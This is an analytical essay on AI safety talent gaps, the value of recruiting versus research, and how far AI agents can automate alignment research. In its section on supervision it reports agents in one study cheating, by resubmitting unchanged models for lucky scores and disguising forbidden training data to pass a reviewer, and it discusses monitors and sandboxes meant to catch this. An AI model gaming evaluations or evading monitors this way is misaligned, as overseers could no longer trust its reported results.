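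Some rejected applicants also keep looking for training. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants in 2026 had applied before. Others probably went to a different programme. If an applicant who narrowly missed a place at MATS joins ARENA and then finds the same kind of job as a MATS participant, MATS will seem to have made little difference, even if neither person would have got the job without training. The study would measure what one programme adds while the others exist, which is what a donor to that programme needs to know. A funder deciding how much to spend on training as a whole would need a broader comparison.

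Choosing participants by lottery from the strongest applicants would give clearer results. When a commenter suggested this for one MATS intake, Kidd objected that mentors volunteer their time and insist on picking the people they work with. He also thought every cohort matters too much to risk weaker selection, and that results would take six to eighteen months. These are fair reasons against a lottery, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants, who have already been accepted or rejected. A programme would still need their consent or another legal basis for using their data.

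Even a clear gap at the cutoff wouldn't show whether the employer would otherwise have hired someone just as good. None of the 17 programmes has published evidence on this. 80,000 Hours comes closest, with 15 headhunting placements in which the employer was not otherwise considering the candidate. Thomas-Walters suggests asking hiring managers, when they fill a post, what they would have done if the person they hired had not applied, and who else was in the final group.

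## Which inputs are scarce

How much the next person adds to AI safety depends partly on which kinds of people the field is short of. An employer loses little if one of dozens of good applicants for a research post goes elsewhere, but it may have to stop growing if it can't find anyone to run its operations.

### Researchers and support staff

Economists study this kind of problem with a production function, a formula that relates output to the inputs that go into it. Suppose the field's useful output *Y* depends on the number of researchers *R* and the number of support staff *E*, who recruit, manage, raise money and run organisations:

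*Y* = *R*^α × *E*^β

Here α is roughly the percentage by which output rises when the number of researchers rises by 1%, and β is the same for support staff. The two groups are complements, so adding people to one makes people in the other more productive.

By calculus, one more researcher adds α*Y*/*R* and one more support worker adds β*Y*/*E*. Dividing the second by the first gives

value of a further support worker ÷ value of a further researcher = (β/*E*)/(α/*R*)

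Suppose there are 2,000 researchers and 300 support staff. One more researcher increases the first group by 0.05%, while one more support worker increases the second by 0.33%. If α is 0.7 and β is 0.3, the researcher raises output by 0.035% and the support worker raises it by 0.1%, about 2.9 times as much. But if α is 0.9 and β is 0.1, the support worker adds about 0.74 times as much as the researcher.

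| α and β | Ratio with 2,000 researchers and 300 support staff | Ratio with 1,500 researchers and 500 support staff | Support staff needed for a ratio of 1, with 2,000 researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 857 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.75 | 500 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 222 |

Nobody has measured α and β. To do so, an economist would have to compare the useful output of similar research groups with different numbers of support staff, and the field has no good measure of that output.

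The formula may also be too smooth. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, a good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. The first such hire could be worth as much as all of those researchers, while a second might add almost nothing.

### How many people work in the field

The numbers of researchers and support staff are uncertain too. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time-equivalent staff worked in technical AI safety in 2025 and about 500 in non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The estimates are based on staff pages, LinkedIn profiles, published work and a good deal of guesswork.

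| Type of organisation | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Technical | about 600 |
| Governance, including government bodies | 223 |
| Non-technical research | 161 |
| Advocacy | 79 |
| Forecasting, monitoring companies and supporting whistleblowers | 26 |

Most of the non-technical staff are not support staff, since many do policy research or work for governments. The technical total includes 48 people at MATS, Constellation and LISA (a shared workspace in London), which exist largely to help other people do research. The count also doesn't separate scientists from operations staff at places like Redwood, so we can't get *R* and *E* from it.

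The current total is probably also too low. One reader noticed that the new edition had raised its figures for past years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. A change of method explains part of that revision, but a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* thought that dozens of organisations were missing.

### The case that generalists are scarcer

In April 2026, Neav Topaz and colleagues at Kairos and Constellation argued in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers. It's generalists* that generalists are now harder to find than researchers. By generalists they mean programme managers, recruiters, grantmakers, chiefs of staff, founders and others who can take on many kinds of non-research work.

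They counted about 20 research fellowships, which they expected to train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and about seven other fellowships, with around 300 places. They also reported that research posts often attract dozens of qualified applicants. Non-research posts may attract hundreds of applicants, but often no more than five have the commitment, knowledge of AI safety and general competence that employers require. According to 80,000 Hours, the policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it tried to hire someone to help run the programme.

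The figures on applicants are better evidence of a shortage than the figures on fellowships. Topaz and colleagues think a few thousand researchers and a few hundred generalists work in the field today. If so, fellowships are training the two groups in roughly the same proportions as organisations already employ them. That is a mistake only if organisations employ too few generalists, which is the point in dispute.

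*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates annual growth at about 21% for technical staff and 30% for non-technical staff, or about 280 new jobs a year. Even if the field is twice as large as the paper's count, there would be only about 550 new jobs a year for at least 2,000 research fellows. Some people attend several fellowships, and others replace staff who leave or find work outside the organisations counted, but the field still seems unlikely to be short of junior researchers.

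Topaz and colleagues based their argument on about 30 conversations with senior leaders and their own experience of hiring and running training programmes. They were also announcing the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for 15 to 30 generalists that Kairos and Constellation run together. 80,000 Hours supports their conclusion, but it uses their estimates of fellowship places and thanks Topaz for comments, so its support isn't independent.

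They deliberately avoid ranking generalists and researchers by impact. But they call generalists the field's binding constraint, and they think additional researchers now bring smaller returns, especially outside the top 10% of research talent. A constraint is binding if relaxing it would raise output, so these claims come close to ranking the two groups.

### What kind of generalist?

Some support work is harder to staff than the rest. Topaz and colleagues distinguish "hard ops", such as finance, law and human resources, from "soft ops", such as managing programmes. An accountant needs little knowledge of AI safety, so an organisation can hire one from any industry. Someone who runs a fellowship has to judge which skills the field will need and which mentors are worth having, and few people outside the field can do that.

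People disagree about how quickly newcomers can learn to make such judgements. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a study based on eight interviews, several staff at AI safety organisations said that a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks. One organisation had hired such a person with no AI safety experience and was very pleased. A commenter doubted that this usually works without a lot of individual mentoring. The interviewees disagreed about research managers, and one thought a good project manager would struggle in that role without a research background.

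If a few weeks are enough, the field could recruit from far more places. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* claims that there are almost no pools of experienced field-builders outside the community. When a reader questioned this, the review's author answered that such people exist but don't gather in any one place where an AI safety organisation could find them. Another reader still found the claim astounding and pointed to the environmental, labour and religious movements, which have employed organisers for decades. The Sierra Club alone has about four million members. If organisers are merely hard to find, that is a good reason to employ a better recruiter, but it doesn't show that few people could do the work.

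The heavy emphasis on research training may also steer people into the wrong jobs. A student who is good at research but outstanding at government work may apply only for research fellowships, fail to get one and leave the field. Those who do become researchers may later have to run organisations because nobody else is available. One interviewee for *AI safety is maturing* described researchers who had become managers out of duty. Another described operations staff who had no background in operations, approached decisions as researchers would and needed their work corrected.

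But for some management jobs, technical knowledge matters more than management experience. A research director has to decide which projects deserve more time, and teaching a researcher to manage people is probably easier than teaching an experienced manager advanced mathematics. This is a reason for people who will direct research to train as researchers, but it doesn't apply to people who will organise conferences or raise money.

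### The case that senior researchers are scarcer

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and concluded that the main limit on technical organisations was a lack of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations look for recruits who need hardly any supervision, and most newcomers don't qualify.

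Suppose 100 senior researchers can each supervise four juniors, and 600 juniors want to work in the field. Only 400 will get proper supervision. Training another junior adds almost nothing, whereas another senior researcher adds her own work and makes four more juniors productive. Treating all researchers as one group in the production function would hide this difference.

Teichman's interviews focused on technical organisations, and MATS trains researchers, so he was less likely to hear about a shortage of event organisers. His findings are also partly compatible with those of Topaz and colleagues. Research managers, who help researchers plan their work and stay on course, can relieve both shortages. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists them among the hardest people to find and says they needn't be great researchers themselves.

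The same review also identifies gaps in information security and policy. Nearly half of the jobs that AI companies had posted on the 80,000 Hours job board required information security skills, yet very few programmes train people for that work. In policy, unpublished evidence suggests that employers want people who understand both the technology and government, as well as experienced political operators. A student who hears only that the field needs "generalists" might miss these openings.

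### Why a job can stay open

A job that is hard to fill isn't necessarily the one where another person would do the most good. *New talent is coming to AI safety*, which continues the study in *AI safety is maturing* with 25 more interviews, reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Another routinely found at least 20 candidates in each round who seemed ready for the next stage. Yet it also reports that many jobs in the field stay empty for months.

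Screening may explain part of this. One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Some employers said they would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. In the earlier interviews, some organisations looked first for commitment to the cause and others for professional competence, so they could judge the same applicant very differently. Training more candidates won't help much when a job goes unfilled because the employer can't recognise a good one.

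Most of the later interviewees were professionals trying to enter the field, who naturally noticed its barriers more than their own weaknesses. Enisa Ismaili, who answered readers' comments on the first article, is also helping to launch a project to close the generalist gap. But the study also includes evidence that employers have some reason for caution, since some applicants with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials.

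Being too cautious about hiring can still waste valuable time. Suppose an organisation needs someone for the next three years and has found a good candidate. If it waits six months for a better one, that person will have only two and a half years to contribute, and must be 20% more productive than the first candidate to make up for the delay. Waiting makes more sense if a bad hire could do serious damage, as a careless head of security might.

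Low pay may also explain why some posts stay empty. According to 80,000 Hours, the median technical job pays more than the median job in field-building, although many field-building organisations offer competitive salaries. If a post is empty because suitable people can earn more as researchers, the employer could raise the salary. If it doesn't, it probably doesn't value the post that highly, unless a funder or a fixed pay scale prevents a raise. A job that stays open is therefore much better evidence of scarcity if the salary is generous.

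Vacancies can also understate what the field needs. New organisations need founders, but nobody advertises for them, and when a researcher reluctantly becomes director, the post is filled but the shortage of suitable directors remains. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that the field has too few founders, only anecdotes and guesses. Some of the larger organisations Teichman studied could have taken more people but couldn't get permission to expand, so they never advertised the extra jobs.

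Teichman found that employers mainly wanted researchers who could quickly carry out experiments on an existing agenda. But he thought that training people who can set new agendas might be more valuable for the field as a whole.

A survey could ask employers how many additional junior researchers they would give up to get one good operations manager. That would help more with these questions than asking which jobs are hard to fill, which can't settle them. If most employers said three, that would suggest a ratio close to the 2.9 in the first example, at least within their own organisations.

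### Money, computing power and access to models

Even the right person achieves little without money or equipment, but money is no longer the main limit for some organisations. Kairos, for example, has raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. It doubled its staff in six months and plans to double it again in the next six.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reports that only 30 to 60 grantmakers work on AI safety worldwide. The $1 billion in AI grants that Coefficient Giving's staff expected to make in 2026 would come to between $17 million and $33 million for each of them. Grantmakers say they leave good opportunities unfunded because they don't have time to examine them. Teams can grow quickly, though. Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, went from four grantmakers to ten in a year, and Coefficient Giving has hired people for this work straight from graduate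 school.

Other organisations may still badly need money. Coefficient Giving probably supplies well over half of all philanthropic funding for AI safety, and it won't support whole categories of projects. A donor who can fund those projects may therefore do more good than you would expect from the total amount of money in the field. Giving to a group that Coefficient Giving already supports may only save Coefficient Giving some money.

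Computing power is scarce in a different way. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, training one of the most advanced models in 2025 required more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars in computing costs. Coefficient Giving, Transformer's main funder, had given just over $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI, which might not have been enough to train one such model.

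Most safety experiments don't require training a new model, and researchers can do a lot with small open models or services like NDIF. It is harder for them to study the internals of the most advanced systems, which companies keep closed. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that many researchers feel they have to join a company to work on such models. Yet some company employees say they have little more access than academics do, so joining a company may not solve the problem.

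When many researchers need the same limited equipment, an additional researcher's share comes partly from the others. Someone who negotiates access to a model or sets up a shared cluster could then contribute more than an additional researcher would. Topaz and colleagues list a shared computing fund among the projects a Generator resident might try, but the resident would first have to work out whether a cluster is needed.

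### Personal fit

The production function assumes that everyone in a group is equally good at the job, but someone choosing a career shouldn't assume this about herself. If an average support worker adds 2.9 times as much as an average researcher, a researcher of average ability would add more by switching if she would be at least 35% as good as the average support worker. If the ratio is only 0.74, she would have to be about 35% better than that average to justify the move.

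Her decision also depends on who would take each job if she didn't. Suppose she can take a research post for which the next candidate is 90% as good, or an operations post that would otherwise stay empty for a year. If the next candidate would do nothing useful without the research post, she would add only 0.1 research-years in her first year by taking it, compared with 0.74 in the operations post, even with the ratio less favourable to support work. But if the next candidate would do equally useful research elsewhere, she would add a full research-year by taking the research post, and research would be the better choice.

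Practical requirements can also make suitable candidates scarce. Some government jobs are open only to citizens or to people with a security clearance, and most work on US policy requires spending a lot of time in Washington. An American lawyer who lives there and understands machine learning has far fewer competitors than an equally able researcher applying for a remote fellowship.

Jake McKinnon, who led Stanford's effective altruism group before joining 80,000 Hours, advises people who would "be good at almost anything" to choose field-building. Such generalists suit small organisations, where one person may have to recruit mentors, manage a budget and calm an anxious participant in the same week. The advice applies less well to exceptional specialists. Someone who enjoys solitary mathematics and dislikes managing people won't become a good programme director just because the field is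 short of them.

People can test their fit before they give up research. 80,000 Hours suggests organising a talk, helping to teach a course or joining a field-building project part-time. An organiser usually gets quick feedback from participants, and her colleagues can see how well she works. If a colleague then offers her a job that has been open for months, that is better evidence that her skills are scarce than any general survey.

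## Time left and the automation of research

A researcher who starts today may have results within months, but a recruiter has to find people, train them and wait for employers to hire them before any extra research happens. If AI systems are going to do most safety research within a few years, many of those recruits will arrive too late to do much of it themselves.

### When recruiting pays off

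Suppose a year of recruiting causes *k* extra people to become safety researchers. They start *D* years from now and continue until AI systems take over research in year *T*. Each contributes *T* − *D* years, so a year of recruiting does more than a year of research if

*k*(*T* − *D*) > 1

which is the same as *T* > *D* + 1/*k*. Here *k* counts only people who would otherwise have done no safety research, and assumes they are as able as the recruiter.

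If she finds about one such person every three years, *k* is 0.3. With a delay of two years, recruiting is better only if people keep doing research for at least another 5.3 years. If she finds one every year, the break-even point is three years.

| Extra researchers per year of recruiting | They start after 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 7.2 years | 7.7 years | 8.7 years |
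| 0.3 | 3.8 years | 4.3 years | 5.3 years |
| 1 | 1.5 years | 2 years | 3 years |

The formula gives a year of research the same value whenever it happens. With a two-year delay, the Center for AI Safety's discount of 20% a year raises the break-even point for *k* = 1 from 3 years to 3.7. At *k* = 0.3, recruiting never quite breaks even, however long people keep doing research.

The value of programmes that only bring people into the field sooner depends less on when AI takes over the research. A course that gets someone started in 2027 instead of 2028 adds one research-year whether AI takes over in 2030 or in 2050. A course that can take credit for that person's whole career adds three years instead of decades if AI takes over in 2030.

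Nobody knows *T*, and planning around the most likely date can be a mistake. Suppose there is a 70% chance that *T* is two years and a 30% chance that it is fifteen. With *k* = 0.3 and *D* = 2, the recruits add nothing in the first case and 3.9 research-years in the second, for an average of 1.17. That is slightly better than spending the year on research, which adds one research-year, even though recruiting will probably achieve nothing. But research may matter more if time is short, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If a year of research is worth twice as much in the two-year case, its average value is 1.7, which is higher than the average for recruiting.

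Tools can make up for the effort put into them sooner than recruits can. The tool in the earlier example would do so after a year of use, or two years from the start if two engineers took a year to build it.

### Learning two jobs instead of one

New employees take up their colleagues' time before they become useful. A person who goes into research goes through this period once. If she goes into recruiting, she first has to learn that job, and later her recruits have to learn theirs. If each takes six months to settle in, and she needs a year in between to run a programme and place its graduates, her first recruits become useful after two years. As a researcher, she could have been useful after six months. An experienced researcher gives up even more by switching, since she could have carried on without any delay.

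In the comments on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, someone asked Bergal whether short timelines favour direct work. She agreed that they count somewhat against programmes for high-school students, but said most capacity building still looks very good because people, including some university students, often start doing useful work within a year of getting involved. Another commenter said some high-school students do too.

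A one-year delay would lower the break-even point for *k* = 0.3 to 4.3 years, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Bergal is also describing what she has seen as a funder, and people who start quickly are easier to notice than people who drift away. Some quick starters, such as Hobbhahn, had already spent years preparing. So when time is short, it makes sense to look for people who are nearly ready. The projects Bergal would like to see include programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area for mid-career professionals.

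Another commenter gave a reason to start recruiting immediately. They expect much more money for AI safety soon, partly from donors connected to Anthropic, and think the field will then have too few people and projects to spend it on. Capacity building takes time to set up, so an organisation founded after the money arrives may be too late to use it well.

### How much time is left

Some of the best evidence about *T* comes from METR, which worked inside Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR used Anthropic's index of benchmark results to estimate that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but was very uncertain about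 this figure. It saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, though it wasn't confident about that either.

The index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster.

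Responding to the assessment, the blogger thezvi wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, less than a year away. thezvi also acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that progress could run into an obstacle. If *T* were under a year, none of the recruiting in the table would be worthwhile.

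But *T* is the date when people stop adding anything to safety research, which could come well after AI starts to speed up the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that research there still advances mainly through people working with AI's help, rather than through AI working fully on its own.

Anthropic's own R&D Automation Index shows similar results. It uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL4, an AI system completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude worked at this level on 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, the level at which AI does large parts of a task under close direction. Claude wasn't fully autonomous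 in any area. Anthropic reported these figures itself, compiling them from internal records such as Slack messages.

Staff opinions are even weaker evidence. In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR gave this little weight because the employees had put little effort into their answers, and because speeding up one person's work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had advised Anthropic to survey more people and offer more precise answer options.

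None of this shows when AI could take over safety research in particular. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities work more than safety work. Anthropic's figures on computing power offer a little evidence on this. In one week in July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power used for AI research and development, but about 12% of what went to AI-driven research. Safety may therefore benefit more than its overall share suggests, although most of the computing power for AI-driven research still went to other work. According to Raj's *AI is now building AI*, Anthropic cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power.

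### Does AI replace human research or multiply it?

Work done before AI takes over research could be nearly worthless or unusually valuable, depending on how people and AI systems work together. The short online essay *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two possibilities.

In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, no matter who does it, and AI systems will eventually do so much of it that a year of human research now hardly affects the total. Anyone who believes this has reason to work on getting useful research safely out of future systems, or to campaign for a pause that gives those systems more time.

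In the multiplicative model, people become managers of AI researchers, and progress depends on how well people direct the work and judge its results. What they have learned by then makes all of the AI systems' research more useful.

Suppose people have done 1,000 years of safety research by the time AI systems do the equivalent of 100,000. In the additive model, one more year of human work raises the total by about 0.001%. In the multiplicative model, if human understanding grows in proportion to the research people have done, the extra year improves it by 0.1%, which adds the equivalent of 100 research-years to what the AI systems achieve.

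The multiplicative model also strengthens the case for recruiting, because recruits don't become useless in year *T*. Someone with a year's experience might go on to supervise AI systems for a long time. But if good supervision takes deep knowledge, ten people with a year's experience each may be a poor substitute for one person with ten years' experience.

One participant in the discussion said that in everyday use, a language model helped them only when they almost knew the answer already, because they could then recognise the convincing wrong answers that usually came first.

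Another doubted that knowledge of a particular problem would be the main limit. They thought people who want AI to solve a problem would do better to work on scalable oversight, meaning methods for checking systems that may be more capable than the people checking them. Better oversight would let a company use a more powerful model at the same risk, and would help with everyone's problems. A critic replied that nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe scientifically, so "the same risk" has no clear meaning without more fundamental research. The answer was that two plans count as equally risky if a company's safety team is equally worried by both. This standard is usable, but it protects people only if the team worries about the right things.

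The discussion also produced a list of what to work on before AI automates research. It includes the oversight problems that prevent people from using AI safely for research, and subjects that AI will be slow to accelerate, such as policy and very conceptual work. It also includes problems that a few years of human effort could turn into ones AI can help with.

### Automated researchers with a clear target

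In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could find ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, flattering users and giving in to tricks that bypass safety training. Chen did the work in Anthropic's fellowship. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read about earlier methods, propose a new one and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the result, and the agents shared their findings on a forum.

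The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the training achieved:

share closed = (trained score − original score)/(perfect score − original score)

A model that went from 60% to 90% would have closed 75% of the gap to 100%. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the scores on them. That mean falls to zero if a method achieves nothing on even one benchmark, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest one.

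For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model on a benchmark they had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues then asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours devising a method. The researchers proposed ideas for seven of the problems. The agents found something better for all seven, in 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, that comes to $128 for a team of five, not counting the chips. A researcher paid $150 an hour would cost $1,200 for eight hours.

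The comparison gives the agents an advantage, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. People submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The study shows more clearly that agents can try many ideas cheaply when a program can score them.

It also provides some evidence against the multiplicative model. The agents did about as well in 30 further runs that started from a human researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction. On these problems, advice from experienced researchers made no clear difference. But people had already chosen the problems, checked the benchmarks and written the rules, so the agents still depended on human understanding.

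In a smaller test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% in audits with Petri, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The audits covered only the same ten problems, so they don't show that the two versions were almost equally safe overall.

### Automated researchers with an open question

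*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a much less defined task. Agents had to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to the NeurIPS conference. An agent had six days for each question, with $3,000 for using the AI model and additional money for chips. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

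They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

The agents mostly failed through poor judgement. One planned to explore ideas for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and finished with more than half of their AI budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the human experts later found most serious. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to rethink the experiments.

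These are only two papers. The graders knew that an AI had written them and may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, but still plan to test newer models.

Both studies mainly used Claude Opus 4.8, so a difference in models can't explain why one set of agents did so much better. Chen's agents received a score after every attempt and could see which ideas worked. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves what counted as a good answer.

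### Will newcomers fall behind?

A commenter on Bergal's post thinks perhaps half of the people who start AI safety work in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. The commenter expects AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into the earliest stages of recruiting.

If half of a recruiter's new researchers never contribute, *k* falls from 0.3 to 0.15. With a two-year delay, the break-even point moves from 5.3 years to 8.7. A recruiter who started at *k* = 1 would need four years instead of three, so the claim most weakens the case for programmes that were already barely worthwhile.

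One reply was that capacity building attracts very able people, who will use AI to improve their work, so they don't need five years of research experience if a model can fill the gaps in their knowledge. The original commenter agreed about the five years but expected that people would soon need some minimum knowledge of AI safety to be useful at all. Without it, they would only be managing AI agents, and another agent could do that.

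The experiments suggest that both sides are partly right. A newcomer who hopes to contribute by trying variations on known training methods is competing with agents that cost $4 an hour. If she can tell when an experiment is too small to support its conclusion, she can do something the agents in the NeurIPS test did badly. But many newcomers learn this skill by running routine experiments. If AI does those experiments, training programmes will have to teach the skill another way, perhaps by having participants review AI-generated research.

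The commenter's claim is about research ability, so it doesn't count against recruiting an experienced security engineer or civil servant, who may already have the skills they need.

### Preparing infrastructure for automated research

One response to these results is to build what automated researchers need. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum where agents shared results, the share of the gap the agents closed on one problem fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. Removing the initial literature review reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each test was a single run, so the exact effects are uncertain, but the system around the model seems to matter too.

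Good benchmarks may matter more. Agents that trained against only one benchmark didn't find methods that worked elsewhere, so each problem needs several. New or rare kinds of misbehaviour have no benchmarks. Chen and colleagues propose a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered problem into a realistic test, and another that would predict which problems the next model is likely to have.

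Automated researchers also need supervision. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, but in some it disguised forbidden training data to get it past the reviewer. A more determined agent could do worse, so Chen and colleagues suggest also using automated research to develop stronger monitoring.

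An accurate automatic judge of research quality would be even more valuable, because developers could use it to train agents on open questions. Kirgis and colleagues see a hint that such a judge might be possible, since the agents' internal reviewer consistently rejected the two weak papers the agents wrote. But it had no good paper to review, so nobody knows whether it would have recognised one.

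The sooner AI takes over research, the less time new recruits have to contribute, but infrastructure such as a benchmark for automated researchers becomes useful earlier, provided it is ready in time. Safety groups outside the AI companies could therefore start raising money for computing power and preparing their software now, then switch to each better model as it comes out.

Like other tools, a system that improves models on safety benchmarks could help capabilities research. This risk is lower for benchmarks that test for deception or power-seeking than for a general platform for running research agents.

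### Cheap tools, scarce judgement

The opposite response is that AI will soon write most research software, so people should spend their time learning to judge research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which an AI system has to rerun the code from a published paper and confirm its results. In 2024 the best systems succeeded about 20% of the time, and fifteen months later they had nearly solved the benchmark. A tool that mainly makes such routine work easier could become obsolete before it saves as much time as it took to build.

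Checking the results is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, where human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Scientists also seem to rely on AI less for the start of a project. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥* (2026), a news report on Anthropic's study of 207,000 research sessions, data analysis made up 33.7% of sessions in Claude's chat and office tools, while developing ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2%, although researchers spend 7.1% of their time on it. That may reflect researchers' habits as much as Claude's ability, since people can enjoy having ideas and be glad to hand over the analysis.

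*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) explains why judgement could be especially hard to automate in AI safety. Nobody can safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a disaster and see what it does, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much it reveals about the model's behaviour in the real world. If they are too optimistic, they may discover the mistake only after someone has deployed a dangerous system.

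Bowkis and colleagues at AISI also expect AI-generated errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. AI systems can also make mistakes no person would think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model it is examining that this is a test. And because many agents share the same training, a hundred of their studies may all contain the same error.

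This is a strong argument for having people who understand the research well, but it doesn't show that more reviewers would solve the problem. Bowkis and colleagues argue that human judgement is systematically wrong on some of these questions. They think developers will have to train AI systems to answer such questions reliably, either by practising on easier ones or by breaking hard ones into parts that people can check. Both approaches need more research before anyone can depend on them.

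Some tools also remain useful when code is easy to produce. Chen and colleagues used the operating system to keep the agents away from the final test, and a separate monitor to read their code. An agent could probably write both safeguards, but someone would have to check that it hadn't left itself a way around them. Petri has also stayed useful for longer than one might expect. Its makers released it to speed up human researchers, and automated researchers now use it to measure their progress.

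Bowkis and colleagues expect that people will at first set the targets and weigh the evidence while agents run the experiments. As automation advances, agents would also propose research directions, and people would evaluate the results and allocate resources, much as a funding body does. Grantmakers and research managers have done this for years, so some of the skills now used in meta work could become central to the research itself.
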